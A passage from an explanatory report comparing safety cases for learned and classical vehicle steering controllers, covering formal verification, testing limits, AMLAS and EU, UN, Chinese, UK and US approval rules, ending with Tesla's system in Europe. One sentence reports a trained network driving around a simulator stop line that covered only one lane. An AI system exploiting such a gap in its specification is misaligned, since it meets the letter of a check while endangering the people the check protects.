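A reward does not contain the requirement in this sense, because training maximises an average and slightly smoother steering could make up for a rare departure from the lane. Some teams use constrained training to keep the expected total of violations below a threshold, but this also limits only an average. The reward therefore shows what the team wanted, and evidence that the policy does it has to come from the other branches of the safety argument.

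As evidence for the design itself, the classical team can use the stability proof or, for MPC, the recursive feasibility proof. The learned team needs a verification tool to produce a reachability proof or verify a Lyapunov function. If the tool succeeds, this evidence is as strong as the classical proof, and sometimes stronger, because it covers the exact network in the car and its nonlinear behaviour. But the tool may fail. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP round, no tool verified the full docking problem, whose network has two layers of 256 units.

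The code that runs a network is simple and does the same multiplications and additions in the same order every time, so its running time hardly varies. An MPC solver may need more iterations on some steps than on others. A learned policy can therefore have a stronger case than MPC on this branch of the safety argument.

The simplicity of the network's code also makes one of the usual checks uninformative. For level D software, ISO 26262 recommends measuring whether the tests exercise every decision in the code. The network's code makes almost no decisions beyond replacing negative numbers with zero, so a few inputs can achieve full coverage while revealing almost nothing about the weights, which determine how the car steers. Coverage tests could also have run both of Coulter's lookahead distances without revealing that they disagreed, but a person could notice the disagreement by reading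 his program. Nobody can find such an error by reading 65,536 weights.

The team building the learned controller also has to check the code that produced the weights. In Sisask and colleagues' work, the network's own code contained no mistake, but the simulator's stop line covered only one lane, and the network learned to drive around it.

### The vehicle and the road

Both teams have to compare their vehicle model with recorded drives, and they can use the same recordings. The pure pursuit team gets a few numbers from its model, such as the 21 cm for understeer, and can measure each one on a test track. If the true figure is 30 cm, the margin shrinks by 9 cm. The team with the learned policy can't do this subtraction, because it doesn't know how the policy's steering depends on the simulator's understeer. It has to test the policy on the real car or prove the policy safe for a range of understeer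 values.

The pure pursuit controller's errors grow steadily with speed and with the sharpness of the bend, so the worst case is at 30 m/s on the tightest bend. One calculation for that case also covers slower speeds and gentler bends. A neural network has no known worst case, so the team using one has to verify the whole range in small pieces or sample it with tests.

Neither calculation helps with conditions that nobody has expressed as numbers, such as fog. For networks that steer from camera images, *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) represents reduced visibility as a set of images and bounds the steering angle over the whole set. For an end-to-end network, the bound gives some evidence about visibility levels between those of two test drives. A pure pursuit car in fog needs similar evidence for the network that finds the lane markings.

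Outside the ODD, the classical controller is more predictable but not much safer. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the tyres can supply about 0.98 m/s² of sideways acceleration, and the tightest bend needs 0.9 m/s² at full speed. Pure pursuit would keep commanding corrections that the tyres could not deliver. An engineer can work this out in advance and set a speed limit for cold weather. The learned policy might slow down or do something worse, and an engineer could find out only by testing it on ice. Both safety cases therefore need the further claim that the car detects when it is leaving its ODD and reaches a safe state in time.

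### Faults and changes

A flipped bit in memory could corrupt the classical controller's lookahead distance or one of the network's weights. Error-correcting memory and checksums protect both equally, so this part of the safety case hardly depends on the controller. The argument about late data does depend on it. The classical team can calculate a limit on the delay and trigger a fallback well before reaching it, while the learned team has to find the limit by injecting delays of many lengths during testing.

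The two arguments differ most when something changes. Suppose the classical team raises the lookahead from 30 to 35 m. The tolerated delay rises from 0.52 to 0.61 s, but the understeer error grows to 28 cm and the heading error to 31 cm, which cuts the remaining margin from 31 to 19 cm. Within minutes, the engineer can see that the change strengthens one branch of the argument and weakens another, and can tell which track tests to repeat.

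Retraining a learned controller leaves the structure of its safety case intact but makes most of the evidence out of date. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) argue in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that if a safety case rests purely on statistics, even a slight modification must trigger complete recertification. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining, revalidation and reapproval. A team can automate much of this work, since a computer can repeat a proof or a million simulations overnight, but road tests are harder to speed up.

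### A worked example from York

AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples such as photographs of road signs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such dataset, because it generates its own experience by driving. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method by replacing the datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. It applies the original criteria for data to the simulator, which must be accurate and cover the operating conditions. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

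Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that drives to a goal past an obstacle and several unsafe zones. It has to arrive in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. These are the results:

| | Developers' test | General verification | Starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
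| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the general tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommended returning to the planning stage. The process worked as intended, because the verification team found a weakness that averaging had hidden in the developers' random tests.

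The evidence for the passes is weaker than it looks in the table. With 1,000 missions, a measured success rate of 60.2% is consistent with a true rate of about 57% to 63%, so it doesn't show that the policy meets the required 60%. By the same reasoning, the 57.6% in the harder test could be below 60% by chance. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the teams compared it with an average. If a quarter of missions spent 40 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent 8, the average would be 16 and the policy would appear to pass.

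A requirement can get lost when it is turned into a reward. This reward subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, so one collision carries the same penalty as 100 steps in a zone. The penalty does not change at the twentieth step, so the reward doesn't capture a limit set there.

The verification team also used a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities exactly from a simplified model, and got a success rate of 60.4%. The team had estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 more simulated missions, so any error in the simulator would affect both results, and the second does not independently confirm the first. The formulas printed in the paper also swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle". Taken literally, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results match the intended formulas, so this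 is probably a write-up error, but it shows why someone has to validate a formal specification before relying on a proof of it.

Because the vehicle exists only in simulation, the example does not address the sim-to-real gap. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat it with a physical robot. They also describe an earlier safety case for a small physical car with a learned component. That case used three of the six AMLAS stages, applied after the component was finished. For perception, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites SMIRK, a learned pedestrian emergency-braking system with a complete safety case.

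### Does the design have to be readable?

Engineers disagree about whether a safety case can ever rest on a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that testing is not enough, and that engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties safety requires. In their view, engineers know this about traditional software but not about learned components, so they should treat learned components as "untrusted black boxes" and check them with other software while the car drives.

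Engineers can write this into a safety case under ISO 26262, which lets them divide a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, with level D for a supervisor and only ordinary quality control for the policy. The safety case then depends much less on most of the branches about the policy, but the supervisor needs a classical safety case of its own. On this view, a network can't reach level D by itself, because much of the evidence for that level comes from people reviewing the design and the code.

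Nolte and colleagues, several of whom work for vehicle manufacturers and suppliers, take the opposite view. They respond to the safety researcher Philip Koopman's remark that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the development process in which every design step has a matching test. They argue that the process had already broken down in the open world, because nobody can list everything a car will meet, whatever kind of software it runs.

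Their example is a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vehicles. If the specification doesn't cover hidden areas, the car may approach too fast to stop. A rule-based planner and a learned one would both fail, and reading the code would not help, because the code correctly implements an incomplete specification. They recommend first defining the behaviour the car must show, such as slowing down where it can't see, and then working out what each component must contribute.

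Classical software can also be hard to read. The slope for the first command in Le and colleagues' cartpole controller had 31,158 terms, even though engineers had written every equation behind it. Fulton and colleagues point out that proofs about classical controllers usually assume that the positions of obstacles, the possible actions of other road users and the effects of the car's own commands on its motion are known. All three assumptions are doubtful in dense traffic.

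The two sides agree on more than it seems, and disagree mainly about which part of the car limits its safety. Nolte and colleagues accept that networks have risks of their own, since a slight change in the input can change the output a lot. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a supervisor may need AI, because it is difficult to perceive the road without it.

For motorway lane keeping with a reliable estimate of the lane, the controller's design matters a great deal, and there is a strong case for a steering law that engineers can read. An engineer can check the safety argument for pure pursuit with a calculator, and a learned policy would have to steer much better to justify giving that up. At a busy junction, a readable steering law covers only a small part of the safety case, because most of the risk lies in what the car perceives and how it predicts other people's behaviour.

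Verifying a network makes it less important that people can read it, because a proof can show why a controller is safe even if nobody understands its weights. So far, such proofs exist mainly for small networks that receive the car's state directly. Large end-to-end systems most need an alternative to readability, but the evidence about their behaviour is also thin. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the public evidence for their safety is still mostly benchmark results.

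## What do regulators ask for before a learned driver may use public roads?

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a car model, which means a government authority must accept the evidence for it. The law on automated driving hardly distinguishes between classical controllers and learned policies.

The main text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 of 5 August 2022*. It defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task, and it doesn't mention neural networks. Its only rule specific to learning requires manufacturers to document the data processing "if continuous learning algorithms are implemented". This rule probably doesn't apply to a policy whose weights stay fixed after training.

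Some general rules are still much harder to meet with a neural network. The manufacturer has to list every input variable, with "a description of how each variable affects the ADS [automated driving system] behaviour". The pure pursuit formula provides that description. Engineers can also list the inputs of a policy with 65,536 weights between two of its layers, but they can describe the effects only through tests or a verifier's bounds.

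### The steps to an EU approval

The regulation covers vehicles that drive without human supervision in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. The manufacturer first defines the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. The car must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, darkness and missing lane markings, and must come to a safe stop when it reaches the edge of its ODD. The list of conditions is open-ended but does not include tyre grip by name, which most proofs about steering and braking depend on.

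The manufacturer then works out which traffic scenarios the car could meet, including rare events and component failures. The regulation sets numbers for some of them. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is at least

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the braking rate (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 s that the system may take to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 s that the brakes may take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 s, or a gap of about 27 m. Engineers could program this condition into a safety filter or use a verifier to check whether a network meets it.

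The cut-in rule applies in all weather. On a wet road where the same car can brake at only 3 m/s², it would need 3.0 s. A manufacturer that relies on braking alone would have to exclude such roads from the ODD.

Across all scenarios, the car must not be riskier than a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The suggested target, given in a footnote, is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/n formula, showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this target takes 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving nonstop. No manufacturer can collect that much driving before approval, so the authority has to rely on other evidence.

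Much of the evidence regulators ask for comes from an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, the processes by which the company designs, tests, releases and monitors its software. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. The authority also makes spot checks on the safety argument and tests how the car reacts to a fault in an individual unit. The regulation requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, but it does not name machine learning as a required skill.

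Simulation may support an approval but can't be its only basis. The authority must conduct or witness physical tests, some on a track and some on public roads. The lane-keeping test is the most direct test of the controller. The car must stay in its lane and move stably across its speed range and on different curves. The test must last at least five minutes and include a vehicle ahead that swerves and another close alongside.

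Five minutes of driving at 30 m/s covers only 9 km. The manufacturer must show that the car "is safely controlled" in untested conditions. A stability calculation or a reachability proof could help show this, but the regulation does not require a proof or specify how many tests one could replace.

After approval, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay and other problems, such as driving outside the ODD, within a month. It must also show in a yearly report that the car performs on the road as it did in the assessment.

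EU rules have also kept these fleets small by allowing at most 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481 of 3 March 2026* adds safety requirements for automated valet parking, so that the EU can lift the limit there first. Valet parking is the easiest place to start because cars move very slowly in car parks.

### Is the public part of the test?

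Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that regulators cannot fully inspect or verify a learned driving system in a laboratory, and that Regulation 2022/1426 adapts in three ways. It limits where the car may drive, judges the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of its components, and moves part of the testing onto public roads and into the period after sale. In his view, this makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment, and approval never resolves the uncertainty about the risks.

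The figure of 30 million hours supports his argument. If nobody can confirm before approval that the target has been met, it can only be confirmed once the cars are in service, and other road users share the risk in the meantime. His description of how the regulation treats components needs some qualification, because the authority does examine design methods and individual faults, although it doesn't have to find out why a network chose a particular steering angle.

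Replacing the network with a classical controller would not end the experiment, because the uncertainty about perception and other road users would remain.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules are a UN Regulation, which countries with type approval can apply directly, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver.

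A learned driver is harder to compare with a competent human driver than with an average one, because crash statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers and there is no separate crash rate for competent ones. A manufacturer therefore has to justify its own estimate, perhaps using a model of how quickly an attentive person reacts.

The UN rules give the safety case a central role. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires a safety case, simulation, track tests and real-world tests. UN News reports that simulation tools must also meet credibility criteria and that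 cars must store safety-relevant data.

In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe autonomy research at the university's engineering group WMG, calls the UN approach "technology neutral". A learned policy and an MPC controller therefore face the same requirements. But the rules set fewer fixed thresholds, so more depends on the judgement of whoever reads the safety case, and two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same network. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but wants governments to treat them as a beginning, not as "definitive validation of this technology".

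The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the draft will count as adopted and enter into force six months later, around 30 January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect in roughly a month. Countries can still opt out of applying it.

### China, the United Kingdom and the United States

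China plans to introduce a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems from July 2027. Li Jun, a Tsinghua University professor, describes it in the Sina Auto (新浪汽车) article *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026). He says regulators are moving from checking individual clauses to making companies prove their own safety. A company would have to explain why its car is safe in the conditions it is designed for (its ODD), and give its supporting arguments and data, its assumptions and the remaining risk. The standard would also legally require monitoring and reporting after sale.

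The question about assumptions may be the hardest of these to answer for a learned policy, because its engineers may not know which simulator features it relies on.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety level similar to that in the UN rules, based on careful and competent human drivers. The government authorises vehicles for self-driving, and a named company is then responsible for how they drive. The Act leaves most technical requirements to later regulations, and the government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

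The United States has no federal type approval. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, not the quality of driving decisions. The federal road safety agency NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, and states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. The US government supported the new UN rules, but NHTSA would have to turn them into American regulations before they became binding there.

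### When the manufacturer retrains the policy

The rules on software updates matter most for learned policies, because retraining invalidates much of the earlier evidence. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, each approved software version has an identification number, which the manufacturer must change if an update alters a unit's function "as far as this Regulation is concerned". The update process must also comply with UN Regulation 156, under which the manufacturer assesses whether an update affects an approved system and, if so, takes the update to the approval authority.

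That assessment is hard to make for a retrained network, which may drive differently only in one rare situation. Under a cautious reading, any retraining alters the function, but the text is not explicit about this, and the manufacturer makes the first assessment.

The car's performance record has a similar weakness. The car's data recorder stores the software version with every event, so investigators can tell which network was driving. But the yearly report gives totals for each vehicle type. If a company retrains its policy every month, a good yearly figure could hide one bad network among twelve.

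The other regimes rely more on general duties. The UN rules require continuous monitoring and an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. Li describes a similar lifelong responsibility in China but does not mention a specific test for updates. In the United Kingdom, the government can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. In the United States, a manufacturer can release new driving software without federal approval, and an update that repairs a safety defect counts as a recall.

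### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

Tesla's driver-assistance system is the most prominent current test of how European authorities judge a learned driver. Tesla first called it Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because of regulators' concerns, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026).

The car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. Regulation 2022/1426 therefore doesn't apply, and neither do the new UN rules, which exclude assisted systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Tesla says that neural networks turn camera images into driving commands. Public descriptions don't show how much of the networks' training is reinforcement learning (RL), so the case is evidence about learned driving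 in general, not RL policies in particular.

The Netherlands gave the system preliminary approval in April 2026. Faisal reports that nearly a dozen countries have followed with national approvals. EU law allows such approvals for new technology that existing rules do not cover, if the manufacturer shows at least an equivalent level of safety. Other countries can accept the first country's assessment without repeating its tests, so these approvals may all be based on the same evidence.

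Approval for the whole EU needs the support of a committee of member states. The committee has discussed Tesla's system at two meetings without voting. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee will next meet on 15 December, and the draft agenda allows for a vote. France will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

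The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, objects to how the decision is being made. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (April 2026), it warned that an "unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on a single national approval. More national approvals have followed, but the objection still applies if they all rely on the Dutch assessment.

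Confidential evidence is normal in type approval. Even under Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer keeps its detailed hazard analysis and only has to let the authority inspect it. Outside engineers can't check that analysis themselves, as they could a published stability proof, so they have to trust the authority's assessment.

Tesla has publicly defended the system with statistics in which cars using it crash less often per mile than the average American car. Like the record of Google's test fleet, these figures measure the software and its supervising driver together, so they don't show how the network would drive alone.

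The human driver is the backup controller here, but unlike the backup in a Simplex design, the driver cannot be proven to take over in time. The junction rules in Regulation 2022/1426 use a reaction time of 1.5 s for other drivers. A car at 50 km/h covers 21 m in that time, and a driver who has stopped paying attention may need longer.

The system may also change before it gets EU-wide approval. According to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026), the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make safety-relevant changes. If Tesla makes them by adding fixed limits around the existing network, such as a cap on speed, much of the experience gathered since April will still apply to the changed system. If it retrains the network, the committee will be voting on a driver with a shorter record on European roads.
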